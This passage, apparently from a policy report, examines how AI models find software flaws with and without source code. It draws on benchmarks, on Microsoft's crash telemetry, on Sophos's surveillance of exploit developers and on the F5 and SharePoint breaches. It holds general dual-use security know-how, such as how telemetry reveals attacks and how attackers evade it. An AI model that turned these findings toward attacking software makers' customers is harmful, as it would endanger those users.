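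A person planted these backdoors, and Grabowski and colleagues describe them as relatively obvious, so 49% may overstate how well February's models could find accidental flaws. But models improved greatly over the following months.

The best evidence of that comes from SRE-Bench, which Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*. They designed it so that no model could have seen the programs during training, because prior exposure can make the tasks much easier. GPT-5.6 Sol took ten minutes and about $2 to finish the job on a lightly altered version of a well-known compression program, but an hour and a half and about $31 on one they had written from scratch. They therefore spent over 5,000 hours of expert time writing 19 private programs, averaging about 17,000 lines, and turned them into 262 binaries with six tasks each. One task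 is to recreate an unpublished file format.

With public safeguards on, GPT-5.5 completed all six tasks for 3.8% of the binaries, GPT-5.6 Sol for 31.5% and GPT-6 Astra for 82.3%. Astra's figure excludes 81 binaries that produced no gradable result, largely because the model refused to work on them. With safeguards off and no spending limit, Astra completed all six tasks for 88.0% of the binaries on a single attempt, and for 99.2% in at least one of four attempts.

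Spence and colleagues also measured how much the models depend on names. Stripping the symbols lowered the scores of the four weakest models by between 50% and 71%. Three stronger models' scores fell by 10–15%, and GPT-6 Astra's did not fall. Software makers can also scramble a binary to make it harder to reverse-engineer. In 2026, scrambling cut Claude Fable 5.1's average from 5.33 tasks out of six to 0.32. Astra's average fell by only 0.10, though its cost per task rose by about half.

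### The same flaws with and without source

The most direct test of what source code adds is to have the same agent look for the same flaw with and without it. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 132 real flaws in open-source web applications. All were logic errors, such as letting an ordinary user act as an administrator. The researchers disguised each application so that models could not simply recall a published report. Six agents each had one attempt at every flaw with the source and one without, with limits of 20 minutes and $5.

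| Model | Flaws found without source (of 132) | Flaws found with source (of 132) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 33 |
| GLM 5.2 | 18 | 28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6 | 9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2 | 10 |
| All six together | 88 of 792 attempts | 143 of 792 attempts |

Source code helped every model and raised the total number of flaws found by 63%. The results do not clearly show that it helps better models less. Opus 4.8, the strongest of the six, found 9 more flaws with it, while GPT-5.4 found 18 more and Kimi K2.6 only 3 more. With a single attempt per flaw, luck accounts for some of these differences. Yang and colleagues also tried newer models and larger budgets on some difficult flaws, but too few attempts succeeded to compare results with and without source code. Safeguards blocked all twenty of GPT-6 Astra's attempts.

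The agents without source had only the running application, with no binary to take apart. Someone attacking a web service hosted on its maker's machines is in the same position. An attacker who can buy the product can also study its binary, so the source may give the maker less of an advantage in that case.

Agents also do much better when the program is identifiable. When Yang and colleagues restored the names and other identifying marks for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%. Part of that gain probably came from training data about published flaws, which would not exist for a flaw that is still unknown. But models also learn how popular open-source programs work in general, and their training data contains much less about a bank's private payment system.

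Companies that sell AI security testing have reported larger effects. One of them, XBOW, runs each new model against a set of open-source applications with known flaws. Its researcher Ziegler (2026) reports in *GPT-5.5* that GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 without source code did better than GPT-5 with it, so an attacker with a new model can find more flaws than a defender who has the source and a model from the year before. GPT-5.5 did so well with the source that Ziegler considers that half of the benchmark no longer useful. He doesn't give separate figures for tests with and without source code, so we can't tell whether the gap between them grew or shrank.

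The largest reported benefit of source access comes from another vendor, Aikido. Brown reports in *Why code access drives higher ROI in AI Pentesting* that tests with source access found seven times as many high and critical flaws as tests without it, and needed about half as many agent runs per finding. The figures cover more than 1,000 tests, but they compare different engagements rather than the same flaws with and without source. Customers who share their source may have larger or messier applications, or may have paid for a more thorough search. Aikido also has a commercial interest in persuading customers to share their code. For these reasons, the sevenfold figure is weak evidence compared with the 63% from Yang and colleagues.

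### Unknown flaws in Windows

The most informative experiment on closed-source products that attackers can buy used Windows. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models look for flaws in twelve parts of the kernel, the core of the operating system, as Microsoft shipped it in December 2025. Each agent had a binary, a decompiler, a debugger and a test machine, but no source code and no hint about where a flaw might be. To get credit, it had to crash the machine and explain the cause.

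Across all the experiments, the agents found 146 distinct flaws that were still unfixed in a version of Windows from nine months later. In the main comparison, GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws for $4,318, Claude Opus 5 found 56, and three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each. An outsider can therefore now find new flaws in Windows for a few thousand dollars, despite Microsoft's years of fuzzing. Most of the flaws leaked information or crashed the machine, but the researchers judged that about a fifth of GPT-6 Sol's could have let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges.

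Kim and colleagues had no access to Microsoft's source, so they could not measure what an insider would have found with the same model. They did test the effect of taking information away. GPT-6 Sol found 37% fewer flaws without symbols, and 67% fewer without the decompiler and its search tools. Each figure comes from a single run over the twelve targets, and the plausible range for the loss of symbols is wide, from about 4% to 54%. Still, the result suggests that readable names remain useful to a very capable model when the program is large, though GPT-6 Astra did well without them on the smaller programs of SRE-Bench.

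Better tools can partly make up for missing source code. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, May 2026) describes a system that guides models through closed-source Windows components. The system found all 64 vulnerable routines in the test set, while standard coding agents missed up to 15. It also produced a confirmed crash in 67.5% of cases, and the standard agents produced none.

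Anthropic has also reported that Mythos Preview can reverse-engineer closed-source software and develop exploits for it. The model may still work better with source code. After its own tests, XBOW called Mythos "extremely powerful for source code audits" but less powerful at validating exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

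### What a description, a crash trace or a patch adds

Besides its source code, a maker may have a private report of a flaw and crashes in its telemetry, and everyone can study a fix once it is public. The benchmark CyberGym gives some idea of what each is worth. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 past flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 open-source projects, and asked agents to write an input that triggers each one. Agents always have the source code. The rest comes in four levels:

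| Level | What the agent receives in addition to the source | Who would normally have it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Anyone, for open-source code |
| 1 | A short description of the flaw | The maker and the person who reported it |
| 2 | A crash trace as well | A maker with good telemetry |
| 3 | The patch and the repaired code as well | Everyone, once the fix is public |

A crash trace lists the functions that were running when the program failed, with the file and line number of each. A software maker can often reconstruct one from a customer's crash report because it kept the symbols it stripped from the product. Real reports are usually less exact than CyberGym's traces, which come from sanitizer builds, because an ordinary program may fail some time after the error and in a different part of the code.

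Adding a description of the flaw, typically only 24 words long, raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 3.5% at level 0 to about 9.4% at level 1. Wang and colleagues found that the crash trace and the patch raised the rate much further. That makes sense, because the typical project has about 390,000 lines of code and the typical patch changes seven of them. The same hints would help an attacker who obtained them.

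These figures are old, however. The best score in the original tests was 22.0%, from GPT-5, but *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports 84.5% for Claude Code running GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Kim and colleagues note that Anthropic has stopped using the benchmark because models have saturated it. Some of the remaining failures may be due to the benchmark, since its descriptions and patches do not always match the flaws they are supposed to cover (*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, 2026).

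If a model can already reproduce 84.5% of the flaws from a description, a crash trace or a patch can add at most 15.5 percentage points, though it may save time and money on the flaws the model can already reproduce. For current models, a private report therefore contains most of what an attacker would need, and the extra detail in telemetry matters less for reproducing a flaw than it did in 2025. Telemetry is still valuable for noticing that a flaw exists.

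### Would a halt preserve the source advantage?

In the test by Yang and colleagues, agents using the four strongest models found between a third more flaws and twice as many when they had the source. This advantage is useful, but a better model can help as much. Without source, GPT-6 Sol found about twice as many Windows flaws as Claude Opus 5, a rival company's model.

Better models have clearly made it easier to find flaws without source code, and much of that change will have happened before a halt beginning in December 2026. GPT-6 Astra can already reverse-engineer unfamiliar programs of 17,000 lines almost perfectly, so its successors have little room to improve at that task. There is more room for improvement on very large products. GPT-6 Sol found 43 of its 116 Windows flaws in the last third of its budget, so it was far from running out of flaws to find, and a stronger model would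 presumably find others that it cannot. A halt would keep that stronger model from attackers, but also from defenders.

During a halt, attackers would still get better at working without source code. Lee and colleagues' system improved results a great deal without a new model, and there are probably many such improvements left. Doria and colleagues found an even simpler one. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, scored 3.2 out of 7 on one of their programs when it had to request the code piece by piece. When they gave it all the decompiled code at once, it scored about 7, as good as the best human analysts.

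Open-weight models might also catch up with the frontier during a halt. The strongest public models often refuse this kind of work, so many attackers have to use models that find 13 to 19 flaws in Windows, while GPT-6 Sol finds 116. If that gap closed, secret source code would protect products less each year. A halt that also covered open-weight developers would preserve more of defenders' advantage, but it would be harder to enforce.

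A maker can do something about this with the models it already has. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, six agents together found 41 flaws without the source. With the source, they found 36 of those flaws and 22 others. A maker that had run those agents on its own code first could have fixed all 58 before an outsider used the same agents to look for flaws without the source. It would need access to models as good as the attacker's and enough engineers to make the repairs.

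## Microsoft and Sophos: finding attacks in crash reports and device telemetry

A software maker that searches its own source code can find flaws before anyone uses them, but it will miss some. Telemetry can help it find those later, usually too late for the first victims but in time to protect other customers. Microsoft used telemetry this way with Windows in 2008. In 2020 the British security company Sophos went further and used it to watch people developing exploits for its products.

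### How Windows Error Reporting sorts crashes

When a Windows program crashes, a box may appear asking the user whether to send a report to Microsoft. The service behind that box, Windows Error Reporting, began in 1999, and by 2009 about a billion computers could send it reports. Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, in *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, explain how it handles so many without swamping Microsoft's programmers. Other companies can use the service too, so suppose the photo viewer crashes on a customer's machine:

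1. The machine gives the crash a label. This contains the program's name and version, the component that failed and the exact position of the failing instruction.
2. If the user agrees, the machine sends the label to Microsoft. Reports with the same label go into the same bucket, a collection of reports that probably share a cause.
3. If Microsoft already has enough examples of that crash, the exchange ends there, as it does for over 90% of reports.
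4. Otherwise the service asks for more, usually a small extract of the program's memory. The extract shows which functions were running and which components the program had loaded.
5. An analysis program with about 500 rules works out which function was probably at fault, and moves the report to a better bucket if necessary.

Microsoft also keeps the symbols for every daily build of its products, with links to the source files for each component, so an engineer can go straight from a crash report to the source code.

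Programmers normally start with the fullest buckets, which makes sense for reliability because a few bugs cause most crashes. In test versions of four Office programs, a quarter of all reports fell into less than 0.3% of the buckets, while another quarter was spread across around 90% of them. A new attack on a handful of machines would produce one of these nearly empty buckets, and a programmer working down from the fullest would probably never reach it.

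Attacks that cause many crashes are easier to spot. In February 2007, malware called Renos made the Windows desktop crash repeatedly, and crash reports rose from zero to almost 1.2 million a day. Microsoft updated its anti-malware software on 27 February, and within three days reports had fallen below 100,000 a day.

### One crash report in September 2008

John Lambert, who worked on security at Microsoft, told the podcast Darknet Diaries that an attack in 2007 showed him how to find less noticeable ones. A customer had reported a zero-day in the Windows software that looks up internet addresses. That software hardly ever crashed, and Lambert's colleagues found that its few crash reports had all come from attacks. Microsoft could have known about the flaw much earlier if anyone had examined those reports.

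Lambert began to study how exploits fail. An exploit written for the English version of Windows may crash the Chinese version because the two differ slightly internally. His team searched for patterns left by such failures and focused on code that attackers were likely to reach, such as the part of Word that opens a document. This cut more than a billion crash reports a month to hundreds of thousands worth a closer look. In a later post, quoted in inks' *The Inside Story Behind MS08-067* (2017), Lambert called himself an "exploit failure engineer".

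On 25 September 2008 Lambert opened a report about a Windows component that had already produced millions of crashes. Most came from criminals attacking machines that lacked a fix from 2006. This report also contained exploit code, but the code used a technique he had never seen in those attacks. The list of loaded components showed that the machine already had the 2006 fix, so the attacker had to be using a different flaw.

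The report did not show what that flaw was, and Lambert knew the company would not act until someone found the faulty code. He read the source code repeatedly without success, then asked a colleague, Andrew, for help. Andrew was reluctant to take an engineer off confirmed flaws to "chase a ghost", so he looked into it himself and found the mistake after a couple of days. It was in every version of Windows and let an attacker take control of a machine over a network without a password. An attacker could also use it to write a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next.

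Microsoft learned from the crash report that an unknown flaw existed and roughly where to look, and Andrew used the source code to identify it. Even with both, two experienced people needed days. Current models' CyberGym scores suggest that they are good at this kind of work.

While others wrote the fix, Lambert used new crash reports to follow the attack from Malaysia to Japan and Singapore. He could see that the attacks came from the same tool because every crash involved the same server in Japan. But he could not tell how many attacks had succeeded for each one that crashed.

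Slides from Microsoft show that the company began its formal response on 6 October and started testing fixes on 10 October. It released the fix, MS08-067, on 23 October, four weeks after Lambert opened the report. The slides do not mention Lambert's search. They attribute the response to "customer reports", which may mean crash reports from customers' machines. In an account published by LevelBlue, another Microsoft responder also remembers that Lambert's team raised the alarm after finding the attack in crash reports.

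#### Conficker

Microsoft normally releases fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, when its customers are ready to install them. It chose to release this one early because waiting until November would have given the attackers nearly three more weeks, even though an early release would show other attackers where the flaw was when many IT departments were not expecting a fix.

The original attacker's crashes stopped the same day. Lambert saw no reports for several hours, or perhaps a day. Then crashes arrived from security companies that had studied the fix and were reproducing the flaw, and a few days later from new attackers. By early December, as Lambert remembers it, the developers of the Conficker worm had added an exploit for the flaw.

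Microsoft had updated about 400 million machines in the first week, roughly 40% of all Windows computers. But according to Jack Rhysider, who hosts Darknet Diaries, 30% still lacked the fix in January 2009, and Conficker eventually infected ten million. Conficker also spread through USB drives and shared folders, so some of the infected machines may already have had the fix.

The early warning protected the people who installed the fix promptly. Conficker spread because others installed it slowly, a delay that telemetry can measure but not prevent. One could argue that the discovery made things worse, because the worm infected millions of machines, while the original attackers were a small group targeting a few countries. That group might have kept the flaw to itself, and Lambert thinks it could have gone on using it for years if it had been careful. But Microsoft could not count on nobody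 else finding the flaw, and a worm that appeared before any fix would have had about a billion machines to infect.

### GWP-ASan: checking a small sample of memory

Lambert's method depends on an attack going wrong. The tool GWP-ASan can find some flaws without an attack, because it detects memory errors while programs are in ordinary use.

AddressSanitizer catches the same kinds of mistake but makes programs too slow for customers to use every day. Google first used GWP-ASan in 2018 to check only a tiny random sample of allocations, the blocks of memory that a program requests while it runs. *GWP-ASan* (Serebryany, Denton and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version. A counter starts at a random number and falls by one each time the program requests memory. When it reaches zero, the program gets a block guarded by forbidden memory on either side, and the counter starts again. When the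 program gives the block back, GWP-ASan makes that block forbidden as well.

If the photo viewer writes an overlong caption into a guarded block, the text can run into the forbidden memory and crash the viewer immediately. The maker then receives a report listing the functions that were running when the viewer crashed and when it requested the block. If the viewer crashed because it used a block it had already given back, the report also shows where in the code it gave the block back. Engineers can usually fix the bug from this report without reproducing the crash.

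Each machine has very little chance of catching a given mistake, so the method relies on having many machines. Suppose GWP-ASan guards one block in 100,000 and catches every mistake involving a guarded block. If the faulty code runs *n* times across all customers' machines, the expected number of detections is *n*/100,000, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

| Times the mistake occurs | Expected detections | Chance of at least one |
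|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 100 | Almost 100% |

GWP-ASan will almost certainly detect a mistake that occurs ten million times, but an attacker who triggers a flaw once on each of 50 machines has a 99.95% chance of escaping detection. Serebryany and colleagues therefore write that GWP-ASan is "not a security mitigation", meaning that nobody should rely on it to stop an attack.

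But it has been very useful for finding bugs. Google's engineers used it to fix more than 300 bugs in the company's server software in 2019 and more than 550 in 2023. In the Chrome browser, it had led to 271 bug reports by mid-2023, and Google judged 176 of those bugs (65%) possibly exploitable. About 80% of the reports came before any other crash report for the same bug. On Android, Google counted 1,972 distinct failures in system software over 60 days. A few of these probably came from faulty hardware, but 54% occurred at least five times, which points to real bugs.

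All of this software had already been heavily tested. Apple's version of the tool found bugs in code nobody had changed for over 20 years. About a third of the bugs Apple fixed with its help involved parts of a program running at the same time and interfering with each other. Such bugs may appear only with unlucky timing, so a billion ordinary users can trigger some that a fuzzer misses.

Roughly half of the bugs appeared only once in Google's data, and Serebryany and colleagues suspect that many more are too rare to have appeared. GWP-ASan is therefore best at finding flaws that customers often trigger by accident. Attackers also look for flaws that only very unusual input triggers, and such input might never occur in ordinary use. GWP-ASan does little to find those flaws and, like AddressSanitizer, cannot detect logic errors.

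### Sophos and the exploit developers

Sophos sells firewalls, devices that block unwanted traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. A timeline from Sophos (2024) describes years of attacks on these devices, which the company links to several groups based in China. The attacks came to light in April 2020 through a strange value visible to the firewalls' administrators, not through a crash. Attackers had used a zero-day to install malware on many firewalls, and a bug in their clean-up routine left the value behind.

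The next day Sophos released a hotfix, an urgent update that most of its firewalls install automatically. The hotfix closed the flaw, removed the malware and made the firewalls send more telemetry. Sophos's analysts combined the new data with records of trial licence registrations and visits to its website. They found a firewall in Chengdu, China, on which somebody had been testing parts of the attack since February.

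Exploit developers need a copy of the product to test on. If that copy sends telemetry to its maker, the maker may be able to see the exploit before its victims do. In June, attackers began using a second zero-day, and the extra telemetry helped Sophos quickly find how they were getting in. Sophos released a fix eight days after the attack began. Its analysts later found that the same attack had been run on a test firewall on 9 April, almost ten weeks before the June attack. Nobody had noticed it in time because they didn't yet know what to look for.

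By then Sophos had also built a "kernel implant", a hidden program that ran in the core of a firewall's operating system and could copy files and logs without the user noticing. On 27 July 2020 Sophos installed it on several firewalls that it believed belonged to exploit developers, and saw them working on an exploit for another unknown flaw. Its engineers reproduced the exploit and sent out a fix three days later. They knew the developers were watching Sophos's updates, so they hid the fix among several unrelated minor repairs.

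This was still too late for a law firm and an IT company, whose firewalls attackers had already broken into with the same exploit. Sophos found some of the attackers' other tools earlier. In August 2020 it copied a piece of malware from one developer's firewall, found no copies anywhere else, and set its products to block it. Two years later it found an early version of a bootkit, malware that hides in the firmware a device uses to start up. When Sophos published its timeline, it had not seen anyone use the bootkit in an attack.

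In November 2023, Sophos combined telemetry with source code, much as Lambert and Andrew had. During a routine search, it noticed suspicious activity on a firewall that already had the fix for a 2022 flaw. The logs showed an unusual error at the moment of the attack. By the next day, analysts had read the source code and found a way around the old fix on some earlier versions. Sophos began sending out another fix the day after that.

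#### How much the campaign achieved

Genkin and Devanny (2025), in *The ‘Pacific Rim’ Campaign*, credit the campaign with denying the attackers nine zero-days, seven pieces of malware designed to stay hidden, and the bootkit. They also report that the attackers took days to develop each exploit in 2020 but over a year by 2022. Ross McKerchar, Sophos's security chief, said that earlier waves had hit tens of thousands of customers and that Sophos later managed to limit or stop the attacks (Uren, 2024, *Sophos's Five-Year-Long Cyber Knife Fight With Chinese APTs*).

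These claims come mainly from Sophos, and "denying" covers some flaws that attackers had already used. An outside researcher reported one such flaw in March 2022, and Sophos then found that attackers had been using it before the report. Sophos learned of another in September 2022, while it and Microsoft were investigating a financial firm's infected firewall. Telemetry helped Sophos find other victims, but it was not how the company first learned of the flaw. The strongest evidence for telemetry is therefore the exploit that Sophos found under development in July 2020 and the malware it copied before anyone used it.

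From February 2021, attackers interfered with telemetry on the firewalls they broke into, and Sophos says they later discovered and blocked the data collection on their own test devices. By March 2024, attackers were switching off telemetry and updates on old firewalls that Sophos no longer supported. Sophos learned most from its telemetry while attackers did not know how much the company could see. Now that Sophos has described its methods publicly, a competent attacker will probably disconnect a test device before using it.

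### Consent and the law

Telemetry requires customers to trust the maker with information about their machines. Windows Error Reporting asks for permission, and the default answer is no. It also removes serial numbers and similar identifiers. But a program's memory may contain part of a letter or a password, and Glerum and colleagues had no reliable way to filter these out. They collected as little of this memory as they could and allowed staff to use it only for debugging and improving programs.

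The service also sent its crash labels over the internet without encryption. Virus Bulletin's *Windows Error Reporting used to discover new attacks* (2014) criticised this while reporting that the security company Websense had shown that crash reports could reveal unknown attacks. Anyone able to watch the traffic could learn which programs and versions a machine was running and where they failed. Sending telemetry this way gives eavesdroppers some of the software maker's private knowledge.

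Sophos's implant raises harder questions, because the company put it on devices it did not own without asking the owners. Uren reports that McKerchar said the licence agreement was part of the legal basis and Sophos was working with law enforcement at the time. McKerchar told The Stack that Sophos knew it was "taking unusual steps" and was responding to people who were building exploits against its products. Genkin and Devanny defend the campaign as consistent with principles scholars and officials have proposed for governments' online operations. They point out that Sophos chose its targets narrowly, took legal advice and did not probe the networks around the Sophos devices. It also chose devices with trial licences, which were unlikely to be protecting a real business.

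In *Analysis and opinion*, Jürgen Schmidt, who heads the security desk at the German technology publisher Heise, calls the implant spyware and objects that Sophos alone decided who deserved it. He asks whether Facebook or Huawei could claim the same right, and whether a maker could use it against people who copy software illegally. He complains that Sophos's account does not show which discoveries required the implant or the additional telemetry. Sophos had not answered his questions about the implant when he wrote.

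The law is unsettled on how far a private company may go against attackers. Schneier (2025), in *On Hacking Back*, mentions that a company can seek permission by working with law enforcement or by asking a court as part of a lawsuit. A large security company with its own lawyers can do either, but most software makers would find it difficult. They can still use ordinary telemetry with customers' consent, which was enough for Lambert to find the attack.

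### What telemetry misses

A careful attacker can leave very little evidence for the software's maker. Suppose an exploit crashes its target once in every 100 attempts and half of all crashing machines send a report, roughly the share for Windows XP. The maker would receive one report for every 200 attacks on average. If the attacker picks only 50 targets, the chance of at least one report is about 22%. If the exploit crashes only once in 1,000 attempts, the chance for the same 50 targets falls to about 2.5%. Somebody at the company also has to notice the report, and Microsoft received over a billion reports a month in 2008.

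Many products send no telemetry, and owners may have switched it off on those that do. McKerchar thinks Sophos had an advantage over other makers of network devices because it also sold software that detects attacks on ordinary computers, so its staff were used to looking for attacks. Its customers, mostly medium-sized organisations, were also more willing to leave telemetry on and accept automatic fixes.

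Most of the work in these cases requires no AI model. Ordinary programs can collect crash reports, sort them into buckets and check a sample of memory, and makers were doing all of this before current AI models existed. The slow part in 2008 was the expert judgement needed to notice that one report among millions was odd and then find the mistake behind it. Existing models could help with both. A maker could have them read the nearly empty buckets that its engineers never open, much as Hugging Face had one analyse its attack data. A newer model might recognise less obvious signs of an attack, but it could not recover evidence from a machine that sent no report.

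New models could also make telemetry less useful. Lambert caught the 2008 attack because the attackers' tool was unreliable, and he thinks they might have stayed hidden for years with a better one. If a stronger model helped attackers write exploits that rarely crash, makers would receive fewer warnings. A halt would keep that model from attackers, but they could still use existing models to test their exploits more thoroughly.

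## F5 and SharePoint in 2025: when private knowledge reached attackers

Source code and private reports give a software maker a lead only while attackers lack them. In 2025 spies stole both from F5, an American company that makes network equipment. That July, attackers began using a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint one day before Microsoft published a fix and 13 days after it began telling partner companies about the flaw. No public evidence shows that the attackers needed an AI model in either case.

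### What the intruders took from F5

F5's main product is BIG-IP, a family of devices and programs that sit between an organisation's applications and the internet, where they distribute traffic among servers and check who may log in. F5's customers include government agencies and 85% of the Fortune 500, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2025). An attacker who controls one of these devices may be able to read or alter the traffic passing through it.

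F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, says the company learned on 9 August 2025 that a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" had got into its systems. The intruders had long-term access to the system on which F5 develops BIG-IP and to the platform where its engineers keep their notes. They copied parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about undisclosed flaws that F5 was still working on. Some of the copied files also described how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment.

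F5 found no sign that the intruders had changed its source code or build system. Two outside companies, NCC Group and IOActive, reviewed this conclusion and agreed, according to F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025).

F5 did not say in its filing when the intruders first got in. *Potentially 'catastrophic' cyber firm breach blamed on China* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) reports that F5's representatives told customers the intruders had been inside for at least 12 months. People briefed by F5 later told Bloomberg that the intruders got in earlier, in late 2023. They said the intruders came in through F5's own software, which its staff had left exposed to the internet against the advice F5 gives its customers, and then did almost nothing for more than a year. Waiting like this is a common way to outlast a company's activity logs. If this account is right, F5 may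 never know everything they took. When F5 said in October that it knew of no undisclosed critical flaws, it was relying on what it called "available logs".

People familiar with the investigation blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, and China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, had already said that the suspected group steals source code from technology suppliers, searches it for flaws and uses those flaws to break into the suppliers' customers.

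### Ten weeks of secrecy and a week to patch

F5 disclosed the breach on 15 October, 67 days after learning of it. American companies normally have four business days to disclose an incident once they decide it is material, but on 12 September the Justice Department determined that a delay was warranted.

F5 used the time to prepare fixes and released them on the day of the announcement. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts 44 new CVEs in that update. F5's security chief, Christopher Burger, wrote that the update covered the high-severity flaws in the stolen information. The company's chief executive told investors that F5 had dealt with every undisclosed high-severity flaw in BIG-IP.

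The same day, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency order, *ED 26-01* (2025), which warned that the stolen code could help the intruders find new flaws and write exploits for them. Civilian federal agencies had until 22 October to update the main BIG-IP products and until 31 October for the rest. They also had to install every later F5 update within a week of its release and disconnect any internet-facing device that F5 no longer supported. An alert from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Confirmed compromise of F5 network*, gave similar advice and reported no indication that the breach had affected customers' networks.

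If F5 had made an announcement in August, every other attacker would have learned that BIG-IP had serious unfixed flaws while customers had no update to install. But customers did not need a fix to take management pages off the internet or disconnect unsupported devices. They could have done both in August if they had known, so the secrecy denied them a chance to protect themselves earlier.

Customers had downloaded the new versions 24,000 times by 22 October. That count is a poor measure of how many devices were safe, since a customer can use one download to update many devices, or test it before updating any.

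### Later attacks on BIG-IP

In October, F5 knew of no attacks using the flaws in the stolen files. The most likely candidate so far for such an attack is CVE-2025-53521, a flaw in the part of BIG-IP that controls users' access. F5 fixed it in the October update but thought an attacker could use it only to interrupt service. In March 2026, F5 learned that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on a device, and raised its severity score to 9.8 out of 10. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reports that the October fix works. But F5 did not say when the attacks began, so attackers may have broken into some devices before their owners could install the fix.

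Two security companies have linked these attacks to the theft. Miller-Osborn (2026), in *Cyber Intel Brief*, calls a link "highly likely", and Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* infers that attackers used the stolen data. Neither offers more than circumstantial evidence. The attackers could also have found the flaw themselves or worked it out from the October fix.

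The official record, CVE Program's *BigIP APM Vulnerability* (2025), states that F5 found the flaw internally and reserved its CVE number on 3 October, eight weeks after discovering the breach. This doesn't settle the question, because F5's engineers may have had notes on the flaw long before then, or they may have found it while checking their code after the theft. The date of the first attack would help, since an attack before 15 October could not have come from studying the fix.

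F5's mistake about the flaw's severity matters even if the theft had nothing to do with these attacks. In October, F5 told customers that it knew of no undisclosed flaw that let attackers run code remotely, but it had just fixed one without realising how serious it was. Customers who install the most serious fixes first may have left this one until later. Intruders with the source code and a year to read it could have understood the flaw better than F5 did.

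Attackers were already using another flaw in the same part of BIG-IP when F5 disclosed it on 22 September 2026. The Hacker News' *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that CISA gave agencies three days to protect their devices. The official notices do not identify the attackers, and nothing public connects them with the theft. However, the flaw affects versions that customers were running in 2025, so it was in the product before F5 announced the breach. F5 then had eleven months to search its code, but attackers used the flaw before F5 released a fix.

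### SharePoint: from a contest to an emergency fix

SharePoint is a Microsoft product that organisations use to store and share documents. The 2025 attacks affected the version that customers run on their own servers. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that in May, the Vietnamese researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrated an exploit for it at Pwn2Own, a contest run by the security company Trend Micro. Researchers win money there for new exploits, and the organisers give the details privately to the product's maker.

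Microsoft prepared a fix for its July update and gave early notice to members of the Microsoft Active Protections Program, security companies that use the details to update their products to detect attacks, ideally by the day the fix comes out. In SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*, Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which runs Pwn2Own, says the first notice goes out two weeks before the monthly update. BornCity reports that, according to Childs, members were notified of the SharePoint flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. The first attacks also came on 7 July, and Microsoft released its fix on 8 July.

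The fix was incomplete, as Microsoft acknowledges in *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025), which says attackers were exploiting flaws "partially addressed by the July Security Update". The earliest attack that Sophos (2025) could confirm took place on 17 July. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that researchers at Eye Security, another security company, saw large-scale attacks on 18 July and soon found dozens of compromised servers. Microsoft then issued emergency fixes for each supported version, ending with SharePoint 2016 on 21 July. The victims included American federal and state agencies, universities and energy companies.

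Customers who had installed the July update promptly were still exposed until the emergency fix arrived. The fix was not enough for those already attacked, because the attackers had stolen cryptographic keys they could use to return later. Eye Security advised customers to replace the keys as well as update the software.

### What is known about a leak

Childs suspects that somebody leaked the details from the partner programme, mainly because of the timing. The attackers could not have learned about the flaws from a fix that Microsoft had not yet released, and partners had been receiving details for 13 days. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak. No public account shows that a partner leaked the details or names one that did.

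The attackers may instead have found the flaws independently, since SharePoint is a valuable target and any attacker can buy a copy. The details could also have leaked from somewhere else, because the researcher, the contest organisers and Microsoft had all known them since May. Childs works for the organisers, so he is well placed to know the dates, but a leak there would embarrass his employer.

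Microsoft attributed attacks to two Chinese state-linked groups, which it calls Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and to a third group based in China. That would be consistent with a leak from a Chinese partner company, but also with the groups finding the flaws themselves. The larger attacks from 17 July are even weaker evidence of a leak, because by then anyone could study the July fix.

If the programme did leak, it was not the first time. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its confidentiality agreement after details of a serious Windows flaw got out.

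On 20 August 2025 Microsoft announced that it had reduced some Chinese companies' access to the programme, according to Windows Central. Members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government would no longer receive working exploit code, only a general written description, Paganini (2025) reports in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*. A leak would therefore reveal less, but the affected companies may find it harder to protect their own customers.

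The restriction would have been more effective a few years ago, before models could reproduce most CyberGym flaws from a short description. In those tests the models had the source code, which outsiders do not have for SharePoint. Still, Microsoft can no longer assume that a leaked description without exploit code is harmless.

### Why more findings make secrecy harder

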